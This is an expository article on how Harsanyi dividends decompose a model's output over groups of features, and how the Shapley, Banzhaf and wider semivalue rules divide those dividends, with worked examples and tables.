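# How Shapley, Banzhaf and other semivalues divide interaction effects among features

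## How a model's output splits into dividends from groups of features

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a numerical score for how much it contributed. These parts are called features, and they can be fields on a loan application, patches of a photograph or words in a sentence. People mostly want these scores for models too complicated to read directly, especially neural networks. Many attribution methods only need to run the model on altered copies of the input.

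A model's output on one input is exactly a sum of terms, one for each group of features. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the wider family called semivalues have different formulas, but each of these rules amounts to a way for the members of a group to split their dividend. Much of the theory comes from economics. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members when different combinations of members earn different amounts. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee turned that rule into SHAP, now one of the most widely used attribution methods.

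### Features as players

A cooperative game has a set N of players and a function v that assigns to every subset S of N the amount v(S) that its members can earn without the others. In *A value for n-person games*, Shapley (1953) deduced from three axioms what the prospect of playing such a game is worth to each player. The paper adopted von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that v represents the game adequately, so that nothing else about the players matters.

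To apply this to a model, we treat its input features as the players. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are visible and the rest are masked. Then v(N) is the output on the unaltered input, and v(∅) is the output when every feature is masked. The output must be a single number, such as the model's score for one class. With n features, v consists of 2^n numbers, one for each subset. An attribution rule that works from v uses only these numbers and has no access to the model's internals.

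A player can be absent from a game, but a network with a fixed number of input slots needs a value in every slot, so masking a feature means replacing its value with a stand-in. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that there was no good test of whether the stand-in removes the feature's information. The simplest stand-in is a fixed baseline value, such as zero or the feature's average over the data. The alternative is to keep the visible features at their actual values and average the model's output over many possible values of the hidden ones. A conditional (or observational) average draws those values from cases that agree with the visible features. An interventional average draws them from their overall distribution, regardless of the visible features. Suppose a medical model is given a patient's height of 190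 centimetres, with the patient's weight masked. The conditional average uses the weights of tall people, while the interventional average uses everybody's weights, including some that hardly any person of that height has.

The choice of v comes before the choice of a rule for dividing it, such as Shapley or Banzhaf, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that the choice of v matters more. Shapley's axioms constrain only how to divide v among the players, not how to choose v, and no division rule can correct a badly chosen v.

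The example from here on is a small artificial model with five features, a, b, c, d and e. Its output is the sum of 3 if a is visible, 2 if a and b are both visible, and 20 if b, c, d and e are all visible. The output is therefore 0 when every feature is masked and 25 when every feature is visible.

| Visible features S | Output v(S) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 |
| b | 0 | |
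| a, b | 5 | 3 + 2 |
| c, d, e | 0 | |
| a, c, d, e | 3 | 3 |
| b, c, d, e | 20 | 20 |
| a, b, c, d, e | 25 | 3 + 2 + 20 |

The natural measure of how much b contributes to the 25 is its marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S), which is the change in v from adding b to a set S of other features. This change depends on S. Adding b to the empty set changes the output by 0, adding it to a changes the output by 2, adding it to c, d and e changes it by 20, and adding it to all four others changes it by 22. There are sixteen such sets and no obvious reason to prefer one, so Shapley, Banzhaf and the other semivalues average over all sixteen, each with different weights.

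### The dividend of a group

They vary because some of the output belongs to groups. The dividend m(S) of a group S is the part of v(S) that no smaller group inside S already accounts for. One computes it from the bottom up. The empty group gets m(∅) = v(∅). After that, each group gets its own value minus the dividends of everything strictly inside it:

m(S) = v(S) − the sum of m(T) over all T strictly inside S

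In the example, m(a) = 3 and m(b) = 0, so the pair a, b has a dividend of 5 − 3 − 0 = 2. Every smaller group inside b, c, d, e has value 0 and therefore dividend 0, so the dividend of b, c, d, e is its full value, 20. The pair a, c has value 3, but a alone has a dividend of 3, so the pair's dividend is 0. The whole set of five features has a dividend of 25 − 3 − 2 − 20 = 0. Only three of the 32 groups have a nonzero dividend, and they match the three terms in the description of the model.

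Unrolling the recursion for small groups shows a pattern of alternating signs. For a pair,

m(i, j) = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

and for a triple,

m(i, j, k) = v(i, j, k) − v(i, j) − v(i, k) − v(j, k) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) − v(∅).

In general, writing |S| for the number of features in S,

m(S) = the sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T).

This is the Möbius formula, which gives the dividend from the outputs on masked inputs without computing the smaller dividends first. For the full set in the example, the subset of size five contributes 25, the five subsets of size four contribute −38 in total, those of size three +24, those of size two −14, and those of size one +3. The total is 0, as before.

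The pair formula can be rearranged as [v(i, j) − v(j)] − [v(i) − v(∅)], the effect of revealing i when j is already visible minus the effect of revealing i when nothing is. If j makes no difference to the effect of i, the dividend is zero. Dividends for larger groups are found by repeatedly taking such differences, which is why Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, describe higher-order interactions as discrete derivatives.

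### Why the split is exact and unique

The property that makes dividends useful is that they add back up to the model's output, for every masked version of the input:

v(S) = the sum of m(T) over all T ⊆ S.

This follows from the recursive definition, which sets m(S) to the output for S minus the sum of the dividends of the smaller groups within S. Adding m(S) to that sum therefore gives the output for S.

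A short calculation shows that the dividends m(T) given by the Möbius formula, summed over all T ⊆ S, equal v(S). When the formula for each m(T) is substituted into the sum, each output v(R) with R ⊆ S appears once for every T that lies between R and S, with sign (−1)^(|T| − |R|). If S has q features that are not in R, there are C(q, j) ways to form T by adding j of them to R, so the coefficient of v(R) is the sum over j of C(q, j)(−1)^j. By the binomial theorem this equals (1 − 1)^q, which is 0 whenever q is at least 1. When q = 0, R is S and the coefficient is 1, so the sum equals v(S).

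Only one set of group terms, each counting only when its whole group is visible, can fit the model's 2^n outputs. Suppose two different assignments, m and m′, both reproduced v(S) for every S, and take a smallest group S on which they differ. They agree on every smaller group inside S, and under both assignments the terms for S and its subsets add up to v(S), so they must agree on S too, which is a contradiction. The recursion and the Möbius formula therefore produce the same numbers.

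A dividend behaves like a logical AND. It adds its full value to the output if every feature in the group is visible, and nothing otherwise. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a bird's head. If the network has a pattern for forehead, eyes and beak together, masking any one of the three removes the whole term. A different pattern for eyes and beak alone would remain if only the forehead were masked.

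Ren and colleagues call these terms "causal patterns" and present the exact match on all 2^n masked inputs as evidence that the patterns faithfully explain the network. The match alone doesn't show this, because the proof above assumes nothing about v. Any list of 2^n numbers, even a random one, has dividends that reproduce it exactly. They also make a stronger, empirical claim that in trained networks most dividends are close to zero and usually fewer than a hundred are enough to approximate every masked output, which would not be true of a random list.

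### Negative dividends

A dividend can be negative. Suppose a model that detects complaints gives a score of 10 to any message containing "terrible" or "awful", including messages that contain both. Then v is 10 for each word alone and 10 for the pair, so the pair's dividend is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. Counting the words separately gives 20, and the negative term removes the excess. Redundant pairs of features generally have negative dividends for this reason. The rule "either word is enough" is simple, and whether it counts as an interaction depends on how one writes the function.

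The opposite case is "not bad", which Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) use in *The Weighted Möbius Score* to motivate interaction terms. If, to use invented numbers, "bad" alone scores −4 for sentiment, "not" alone scores −1, and the phrase scores +2, the pair's dividend is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. This dividend is larger than the two words' separate effects combined and has the opposite sign.

Economists usually study games in which combining two separate groups never lowers their total payoff. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, notes that a pair's dividend cannot be negative in such games, but the dividend of a group of three can. Suppose three players decide by majority vote, so that any two or all three together earn 1 and a single player earns 0. Each of the three pairs has a dividend of 1, and these add up to 3, so the trio's dividend is −2. Model outputs do not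 satisfy even the economists' restriction, since revealing one more feature can easily lower a score. An analyst should therefore expect negative dividends for feature groups of every size.

### Where the decomposition comes from

For each non-empty group T, the unanimity game on T assigns 1 to any set containing all of T and 0 to every other set. Shapley had already shown that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. The five-feature model is 3 times the unanimity game on a, plus 2 times the one on a and b, plus 20 times the one on b, c, d and e. Dehez notes in the journal version of the paper (2017) that Shapley used this decomposition to prove that only one value satisfies the axioms.

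John Harsanyi interpreted the weights on unanimity games as payments in a bargaining model, first in 1959 and then in Harsanyi (1963), *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*. In this model, each coalition guarantees its members a payment on top of what they receive from the other coalitions they belong to. The weight on the coalition's unanimity game is the size of that payment, which is why it is called a dividend. Harsanyi also showed that if every coalition splits its dividend equally among its members, each player receives their Shapley value in total.

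Forré and Jansma trace this mathematics to work by Euler and Gauss on whole numbers not divisible by any square larger than 1, and to August Möbius, who first used it to invert functions in 1832. The number 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 illustrates the link to groups of features. Its eight divisors correspond one to one with the eight subsets of {2, 3, 5}, and Möbius's rule for undoing a sum over divisors becomes the alternating sum over subsets. In 1964 Gian-Carlo Rota extended the rule from divisibility to partial orders in general, which unified several counting techniques that mathematicians had treated separately, including the principle of inclusion and exclusion. Il Idrissi and colleagues use Rota's version to prove that dividing up the dividends always divides up the whole of v.

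Because of this scattered history, the same number goes by many names. Forré and Jansma call it "synergy", Ren and colleagues call it "causal effect", and Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call it "Möbius score". Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld also show that it coincides with a general form of the "mediated interaction effect" from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how a treatment works through intermediate variables. The terms are interchangeable as long as the value function is the same.

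### Dividends as functions of the input

Each input produces its own list of 2^n outputs, so each dividend is a function of the input. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, describe these functions for any value function that meets a condition they call subset compliance. This condition requires that v(N) equal the model's actual output f(x) and that v(S) depend on the input only through the features in S. Conditional averages, interventional averages and a fixed baseline all satisfy it.

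Under that condition the dividend of a group depends on the features of that group and no others. The reason is visible in the Möbius formula, since m(S) combines only outputs v(T) with T inside S. Adding up all the dividends then gives

f(x) = the sum over all groups S of f_S(x_S),

where x_S stands for the features in S and f_S is the dividend of S as a function of them. Statisticians call a sum of this form a generalized additive model. The ordinary version has one curve per feature and no interactions, and people like it because they can plot each curve and read it. Once every group may have its own term, any function at all can take this form, so the theorem does not make a neural network readable.

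The choice of how to mask features singles out one decomposition of the model among infinitely many. With a baseline of 0, the function x₁x₂ has a single dividend, x₁x₂, for the interaction between its two features. With a baseline of 1, it splits into 1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1), which has a constant, two single-feature terms and an interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of writing f as a sum of group terms arises from some value function. Let v(S) be the sum of the terms for groups inside S. This v is subset-compliant, and its dividends are the original terms. Choosing how to mask features is therefore equivalent to choosing how to write the model as a sum of group terms.

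Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld consider a polynomial in two features, with a linear and a squared term for each and a product term β₅x₁x₂. When masked features are replaced by zero, the pair's dividend is β₅x₁x₂, and each feature's own dividend is the sum of its linear and squared terms. The order of a dividend is therefore the number of distinct features in its group, so even a highly nonlinear function of a single feature has order one.

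The condition can fail when regions of an image are masked by blurring, a common method, because a pixel's blurred replacement still depends on its original value and on its neighbours. The dividends for a single image still add up exactly, but the dividend of a group of pixels now changes when pixels outside the group do, so the dividends can no longer be read as terms of a generalized additive model.

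### How much the masking matters

The choice of masking can change the sign of an interaction. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the two features follow standard normal distributions with correlation ρ. For the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the output is 3, and the three kinds of masking split it as follows.

| Masking | Empty group | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair |
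|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional average | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Every row adds up to 3. With the conditional average, the pair's dividend is negative because seeing x₁ = 1 already raises the expected value of x₂, and with it the model's expected output. The two features are partly redundant, like "terrible" and "awful", but here the redundancy is in the data. Without the product term, the model is just x₁ + x₂ and has no interaction, yet the conditional average still gives the pair a dividend of −1 at this input.

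Bordt and von Luxburg state more generally that if a model contains no interactions among more than k features, the interventional average gives no dividends of order above k. The conditional average has the same guarantee when the features are statistically independent, but they show that the guarantee can fail otherwise. This is a fair argument for the interventional average if the aim is to describe the model, though it requires running the model on combinations of values that never occur. Il Idrissi and colleagues object to the effect of correlation on the conditional version for a similar reason. They favour a value function built from oblique projections, whose Shapley values for this model do not depend on ρ.

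Fixed baselines can also turn a single interaction into several large dividends that mostly cancel. Ren and colleagues give the example of w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), which equals w at x_p = 3, x_q = 4. With baselines of 2 and 3, the only nonzero dividend is w, for the pair. With baselines of 1 and 1, there are four: 2w for the empty group, −4w and −3w for the single features, and 6w for the pair. These still add up to w. Ren and colleagues prove that in functions of this product form, m′ wrong baselines can split one pattern into as many as 2^m′ patterns.

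They turn this into a test of masking methods. For each method they compute a ratio that measures how much of the original patterns survives masking plus how much masking adds, so lower is better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a zero baseline scored 1.17, a mean baseline 0.30 and the conditional average 0.38. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same methods scored 0.66, 0.80 and 0.40. Baselines that Ren and colleagues learned did best on both, at 0.22 and 0.12. The mean baseline beat the zero baseline on MNIST but lost to it on CIFAR-10, so neither looks like a safe default. The learned baselines' win is less impressive than it looks, because Ren and colleagues define the best baseline as the one that gives the simplest set of patterns, and the ratio measures much the same thing. It is a reasonable assumption, but still an assumption, that the simplest decomposition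 is also the truest one for a given network.

Computing all the dividends for n features takes 2^n masked outputs, which is 32 for the five-feature example and more than a million for twenty features. If v is an average over samples, each output also has a sampling error, and the Möbius formula for a group of k features combines 2^k outputs. When the errors are independent and of equal size, the error in the dividend is 2^(k/2) times the error in a single output, or about eleven times for k = 7. Bordt and von Luxburg encountered this problem with a checkerboard function whose only nonzero dividend belongs to one group of known size. With up to a million samples, they recovered a three-feature checkerboard precisely. For seven features, they could reliably detect the large interaction but could not measure it precisely, and small samples produced spurious dividends for smaller groups.

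### What adding one feature changes

Dividends also explain the varying marginal contributions of b. Take any set S that does not contain feature i, and write both v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) as sums of dividends. The groups inside S ∪ {i} either contain i or do not. Those that do not are exactly the groups inside S, and they cancel in the subtraction. What remains is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = the sum of m(T ∪ {i}) over all T ⊆ S.

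The marginal contribution of i to S is the sum of the dividends of all groups made up of i and any members of S, including i alone. Adding b to {a} completes the groups {b} and {a, b}, with dividends 0 and 2, so the output rises by 2. Adding b to the other four features completes sixteen groups, of which two have non-zero dividends, 2 and 20, so the output rises by 22.

The identity also implies that a feature i is irrelevant, meaning all its marginal contributions are zero, exactly when every group containing i has a zero dividend. If those dividends are zero, so are the marginal contributions. Conversely, if all the marginal contributions are zero, applying the identity with S = ∅ gives m(i) = 0, then applying it with single-feature sets gives m(i, j) = 0 for every j, and so on for larger groups. Dehez records this equivalence for games in general.

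Since each marginal contribution is a sum of dividends, any weighted average of marginal contributions is a weighted sum of dividends, and the rules can differ only in those weights. In the example, one can add b to sixteen sets. Eight of them contain a, and only two contain all of c, d and e, so the dividend of 2 enters eight of b's marginal contributions and the dividend of 20 enters two. The effect on b's score depends on how a rule weights the sixteen sets. The Shapley value gives each member of a k-feature group 1/k of the group's dividend, and the Banzhaf value gives each member 1/2^(k−1).

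## How Shapley and Banzhaf divide a dividend

If feature i belongs to a group of k features, adding i to a set S of other features brings the group's dividend into the output only when S already contains the other k − 1 members. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both the expected marginal contribution of i to a randomly drawn S, so i's share of the dividend is the probability that S contains those k − 1 members. The two rules differ only in how they draw S.

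### Two ways to draw the set

For the Shapley value, S is the set of features that come before i in a random order of all the features, with every order equally likely. The other k − 1 members of the group are all in S exactly when i comes last among the k. Each member is equally likely to come last, so this happens with probability 1/k. Features outside the group don't affect this probability.

For the Banzhaf value, S includes each feature other than i independently with probability 1/2, so it contains all the other k − 1 members of the group with probability 1/2^(k−1). Counting sets gives the same answer, since 2^(n−k) of the 2^(n−1) sets that i could join contain the rest of the group.

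Adding up over all the groups T that contain i gives both scores in terms of dividends:

Shapley score of i = the sum of m(T) / |T|

Banzhaf score of i = the sum of m(T) / 2^(|T|−1)

These formulas hold whatever the "features" are. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, applies them to an AI agent's stored memories, where v is the agent's expected success with a given set of memories.

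Textbooks usually define the Shapley value by a weight on each set S instead, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. This is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since the features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write the same weight as 1 divided by n times C(n − 1, |S|). This is the probability of drawing S by picking a size from 0 to n − 1 uniformly at random, then picking a set of that size uniformly from the other features. With five features the weights are as follows.

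| Size of S | Number of such sets | Shapley weight of each | Banzhaf weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

With five features, the Shapley value gives each size of S, the set of other features present, a total weight of 1/5. The Banzhaf value gives the sets of two a total weight of 3/8 and the set of all four other features only 1/16. A feature receives a share of a group's dividend only from sets S that contain the rest of the group. For a large group, those sets include most of the other features, so large groups count for more under Shapley. For a group of all five features, only the set of all four others qualifies, and its weight is 1/5 under Shapley and 1/16 under Banzhaf.

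The coin and the random order are closely related. Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. A feature that arrives at time p finds each of the others already there with probability p, so it finds the rest of its group of k features there with probability p^(k−1). Averaged over all p from 0 to 1, that is 1/k, the Shapley share. The Banzhaf value instead fixes p at 1/2. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, describe this geometrically by treating the sets of features as corners of an n-dimensional cube and extending v smoothly to the inside. A feature's Banzhaf value is the slope of the extended function in that feature's direction at the cube's centre, and its Shapley value is the average of that slope along the diagonal from "nothing visible" to "everything visible". Other values of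 p give further semivalues, which *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) computes for decision trees.

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as an assumption about which sets are more likely, or more relevant, to consider. "Likely" has a plain meaning in a parliament, where coalitions do form, but less meaning for a model, which normally runs with all its features visible. Neither lottery describes what happens to the model in use, so the case for either has to rest on relevance or on the properties of the resulting scores.

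### How much of each dividend the rules pay out

Multiplying a rule's share by k gives the fraction of the dividend that the whole group receives.

| Group size k | Shapley share | Shapley total | Banzhaf share | Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1 | 1/512 | about 2% |

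The Shapley shares of a dividend always add up to 1, so Shapley scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), a property called efficiency. Random orders show why without using dividends. If we reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change it causes, the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅) in every order, and therefore also on average. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the same holds for any probability distribution over orders, including those that favour some orders. The Banzhaf value has no such guarantee, because each feature joins its own random sets, and these additions do not form a single sequence.

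The rules agree completely on orders one and two. For the complaint detector, where "terrible" and "awful" each have a dividend of 10 and the pair has −10, both rules give each word 10 − 5 = 5. Any gap between the sum of the Banzhaf scores and v(N) − v(∅) therefore comes from groups of three or more. A group of k features leaves the fraction 1 − k/2^(k−1) of its dividend unpaid, so

v(N) − v(∅) − the sum of the Banzhaf scores = the sum of (1 − |T|/2^(|T|−1)) m(T) over all groups T with at least three members.

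Banzhaf values can add up to more or less than the whole game is worth. The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed his index in 1965 to measure the power of voters, and Pradeep Dubey and Shapley analysed it in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979). It depends on the number of ways in which a voter can swing the outcome, whereas the older Shapley-Shubik index depends on the number of orders of support in which the voter completes the winning coalition. Suppose three voters decide by majority. The second supporter always completes the majority, and each voter comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. A voter swings the result when exactly one of the other two is in favour, which is true of two of the four possible sets of other supporters, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. The Banzhaf values add up to 3/2, while the game is worth 1.

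The excess comes from the trio's dividend. Each pair has a dividend of 1 and the trio has −2. Each voter belongs to two pairs and gets half of each pair's dividend under both rules, for a total of 1. Shapley then adds a third of the −2, while Banzhaf adds only a quarter. The sum of the Banzhaf scores tends to be below v(N) − v(∅) when the high-order dividends are mostly positive and above it when they are mostly negative. If exact Banzhaf scores don't sum to v(N) − v(∅), the model must have interactions of order three or more. It can also have them when the scores do sum to it, because the errors from positive and negative dividends can cancel.

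### The scores in the five-feature example

The model from the previous section has dividends of 3 for a, 2 for the pair {a, b}, and 20 for the group {b, c, d, e}. Each feature's score is the sum of its shares of these dividends.

| Feature | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| b | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| c | 5 | 2.5 |
| d | 5 | 2.5 |
| e | 5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 25 | 15 |

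The Shapley scores add up to the full output of 25. The Banzhaf scores fall short by 10, half of the four-way dividend, because Banzhaf distributes only half of a dividend when k = 4. Feature a has the same score under both methods because it belongs to no group larger than a pair.

Under Shapley, b is the most important feature and a the least important, while under Banzhaf a ranks first and b second. Both columns use the same model, masking and 32 outputs.

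The sixteen sets that b can join give the same numbers. Seven of them contain neither a nor all of c, d and e, and b adds nothing to those. Another seven contain a but not all of c, d and e, and b adds 2 to each. It adds 20 to the set c, d, e and 22 to the set of all four other features. The plain average is (14 + 20 + 22)/16 = 3.5. The Shapley weights put a total of 3/10 on the seven sets where b adds 2, 1/20 on the set c, d, e, and 1/5 on the set of all four, which gives 0.6 + 1 + 4.4 = 6. Nearly three quarters of b's Shapley score therefore comes from the set of all four other features.

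The Banzhaf score is also the difference between two averages. The average output is 5 over the sixteen masked inputs that show b and 1.5 over the sixteen that hide it, so b's score is 3.5. One batch of randomly masked inputs is therefore enough to estimate every feature's Banzhaf score, because the same batch can be split for each feature into inputs that show it and inputs that hide it.

Multiplying every Banzhaf score by 25/15 would correct the sum but give feature a too much. Its score would rise from 4 to about 6.7, although the dividends of all the groups that contain a total only 5. The excess comes from the part of the dividend of the group b, c, d, e that Banzhaf leaves undistributed, and a is not in that group. The rescaling also leaves the order of the features unchanged, so a would still rank above b.

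If the 20 is replaced by a positive number D, Shapley ranks b above a when 1 + D/4 exceeds 4, that is, when D is above 12. Banzhaf does so when 1 + D/8 exceeds 4, that is, when D is above 24. The two rules therefore disagree about which of a and b matters more when D is between 12 and 24, and agree outside that range. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Banzhaf scores often rank features much as Shapley scores do in practice. This is unsurprising for trees, because Thies and colleagues show that a group of features in a tree has an interaction only if all its members appear on one path from the root to a leaf, so shallow trees have interactions only within small groups. If no path tests more than two features and the masking uses a fixed baseline or the interventional average, the two rules give identical scores. The similar rankings are thus partly due to the structure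 of trees, and can't be counted on for a model with many large dividends.

### How far apart the two rules are

In *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, Feys (2026) proposes a way to measure how much the two rules differ in general, which one example cannot show. Since both rules are linear, each is fully described by how it divides a dividend of 1 for every non-empty group. For each group, Feys squares the difference between what each player receives under the two rules. The sum of these squares over all players and groups is the squared distance between the rules.

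With four players, the squared distance between the Shapley and Banzhaf rules is 7/48, or about 0.15. Single players and pairs contribute nothing, because both rules divide their dividends the same way. In a trio, each member receives 1/3 of the dividend under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf, a difference of 1/12. Squaring this difference and summing over the three members of each of the four trios gives 1/12. In the group of all four, each member receives 1/4 under Shapley and 1/8 under Banzhaf, which adds 1/16.

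Feys compares this with three other rules from economics. Equal division gives every player v(N)/n, whatever the player contributes. Equal surplus division first gives each player what they earn alone, then splits the remainder equally. The solidarity value also adds players in a random order, but each new player receives the average marginal contribution of everyone in the set, including their own.

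| Rule, with four players | Squared distance from Shapley | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.15 | about 1% |
| Equal surplus division | 1.83 | about 38% |
| Solidarity | 2.19 | about 99.6% |
| Equal division | 4.83 | 100% |

R² is the fraction of a rule's squared distance from Shapley that lies along the straight line through the Shapley value and equal division. Points on this line are mixtures of the two, such as 70% Shapley and 30% equal division. The solidarity value differs from Shapley almost entirely by being more egalitarian, so nearly all of its distance lies along the line. Banzhaf is by far the closest of the four rules to Shapley, but its R² is only 1% because its difference from Shapley is almost at right angles to the line.

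It is so small at four players because the line from Shapley to equal division mostly reflects how the two divide the dividends of small groups. Equal division gives three quarters of a single player's dividend to the other three players, and half of a pair's dividend to the two players outside it. Groups of one and two account for 4.5 of the 4.83 in squared distance between equal division and Shapley, and Banzhaf and Shapley divide the dividends of those groups identically.

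Banzhaf's R² rises towards 1/2 as players are added. With many players, most groups contain about half of them, and Banzhaf distributes almost none of the dividend of such a large group. Moving from Shapley to Banzhaf therefore takes nearly the whole dividend from the group's k members without giving it to anyone, while moving from Shapley to equal division transfers a fraction 1 − k/n of it to the outsiders. The share of the squared Banzhaf change that lies along the line from Shapley to equal division is also about 1 − k/n, which is close to 1/2 because k is about n/2.

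By Feys's formulas, Banzhaf is closer to Shapley than equal division is when there are at most twelve players, and farther away when there are more. As the number of players grows, Banzhaf's squared distance from Shapley approaches twice that of equal division. Shapley and Banzhaf are therefore close for a handful of features and far apart for the hundreds of words or image patches that people usually want to explain, at least if every group counts equally.

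The distance depends heavily on treating a dividend of 1 as the same size for every group. Feys proves that the distance is the same in any orthonormal basis of games, but "orthonormal" is defined by an inner product built from the dividends, so the choice remains. With twenty features there are about a million groups, most of them with seven to thirteen members, and these dominate the distance. For one input to a trained network, the difference between the Shapley and Banzhaf scores depends mostly on the few dividends that Ren and colleagues find to be far from zero, and on how many features each one involves, so a distance computed over all possible games is a poor guide to it.

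Feys takes the result as a sign that Banzhaf measures influence, whereas Shapley and the egalitarian rules allocate value. This distinction bears on the claim by Il Idrissi and colleagues that efficiency is the critical property for explaining models because it ties the scores to the output under study. If the aim is to split the 25 in the example among five features, Banzhaf fails because it leaves 10 unassigned. If the aim is to measure how much the output changes on average when b appears and every other feature has an even chance of being visible, the right answer is 3.5, not 6.

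## The whole family of semivalues and the shares it allows

The Banzhaf value satisfies every condition that singles out the Shapley value except efficiency. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) worked out every rule that becomes possible when efficiency is dropped, and called these rules semivalues. They wanted scores that describe a player's prospects in a given role, and they saw no need for efficiency there, though it is a natural requirement when people divide a payment.

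### Four axioms

A semivalue gives every player in every finite game a score, subject to four axioms:

- Linearity: adding two games adds their scores, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies every score by it.
- Symmetry: renaming the players moves the scores along with the names and changes nothing else.
- Monotonicity: if adding players never lowers v, no score is negative.
- Projection: if v is just a sum of fixed amounts, one for each player present, each player's score is their own amount.

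"Every finite game" means a game with any finite number of players. Dubey and colleagues draw the players from an infinite pool, but only finitely many affect v in any one game, so adding a player who never affects v leaves the other players' scores unchanged.

By linearity, a rule is fully determined by the scores it gives in games where one group has a dividend of 1 and all other dividends are 0. By symmetry, all members of that group get the same score. Players outside the group get 0. Their scores cannot be negative, because the value of this game never falls as players join. To see that they cannot be positive either, we can use the game whose value is the number of group members present, minus 1 when the whole group is there. Its value also never falls, so an outsider's score in it cannot be negative. That score is 0 minus the outsider's score in the first game, so the score in the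 first game cannot be positive.

A semivalue is then determined by one number for each group size k, the share q_k of the group's interaction effect that each member receives. The projection axiom makes q_1 equal to 1, and the monotonicity axiom restricts the other shares.

### Which lists of shares are possible

Suppose a game has value 1 when player x is joined by y or z, and 0 otherwise. The pairs {x, y} and {x, z} each have a dividend of 1, and the trio has a dividend of −1 to remove the double counting, so player y's score is q_2 − q_3. Adding a player never lowers the game's value, so this score cannot be negative, and q_3 cannot exceed q_2. If w can also take the place of y or z, y's score becomes q_2 − 2q_3 + q_4, which cannot be negative either.

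These scores are also the weights that the rule puts on particular sets. In the game with x, y and z, y's marginal contribution is 1 when y joins exactly {x} and 0 otherwise, so y's score, q_2 − q_3, is the weight on {x}. With more players, the weight on the set a player joins comes from taking differences of the shares repeatedly, once for each other player left out of the set. A list of shares belongs to a semivalue exactly when these differences are non-negative at every order, so the shares never rise with k, the drops between them never grow, and so on.

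Mathematicians already knew which sequences pass this test. By a theorem of Felix Hausdorff, a sequence that starts at 1 passes it exactly when there is a probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 such that

q_k = the average of t^(k−1), with t drawn from the distribution,

and there is only one such distribution. These averages are the distribution's moments, so q_k is its (k−1)th moment. It is easy to see that moments pass the test. The difference q_2 − 2q_3 + q_4, for example, is the average of t(1 − t)², which cannot be negative. Hausdorff's contribution was the converse. Dubey and colleagues combined it with the argument about differences to get their theorem, which matches each semivalue with one distribution and each distribution with one semivalue.

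Feature i's score is its average marginal contribution to a random set S, built by drawing t from this distribution and then including each other feature independently with probability t. For a given t, S contains the other k − 1 members of a group of k features with probability t^(k−1), and averaging this over t gives the share above.

Dubey and colleagues' alternative proof starts from this picture. For a fixed player i, the weights form a probability distribution over sets S of other players, and the distributions for pools of different sizes are consistent with one another. They therefore describe an infinite sequence of yes-or-no variables, one for each other player, recording whether that player is in S. By symmetry, the order of these variables makes no difference. Bruno de Finetti had proved that any such sequence can be generated by choosing a coin's bias t at random and then tossing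 that coin once for each variable.

### Familiar rules as distributions

The rule is Shapley when t is uniform between 0 and 1, and Banzhaf when t is always 1/2. Fixing t at another probability p gives a weighted Banzhaf value, with share p^(k−1). If t is always 1, S contains every other feature, and the score is the drop in output when i alone is masked. This leave-one-out score gives each feature the whole dividend of every group it belongs to. If t is always 0, the score is v(i) − v(∅), the effect of revealing i on its own, and interactions don't count.

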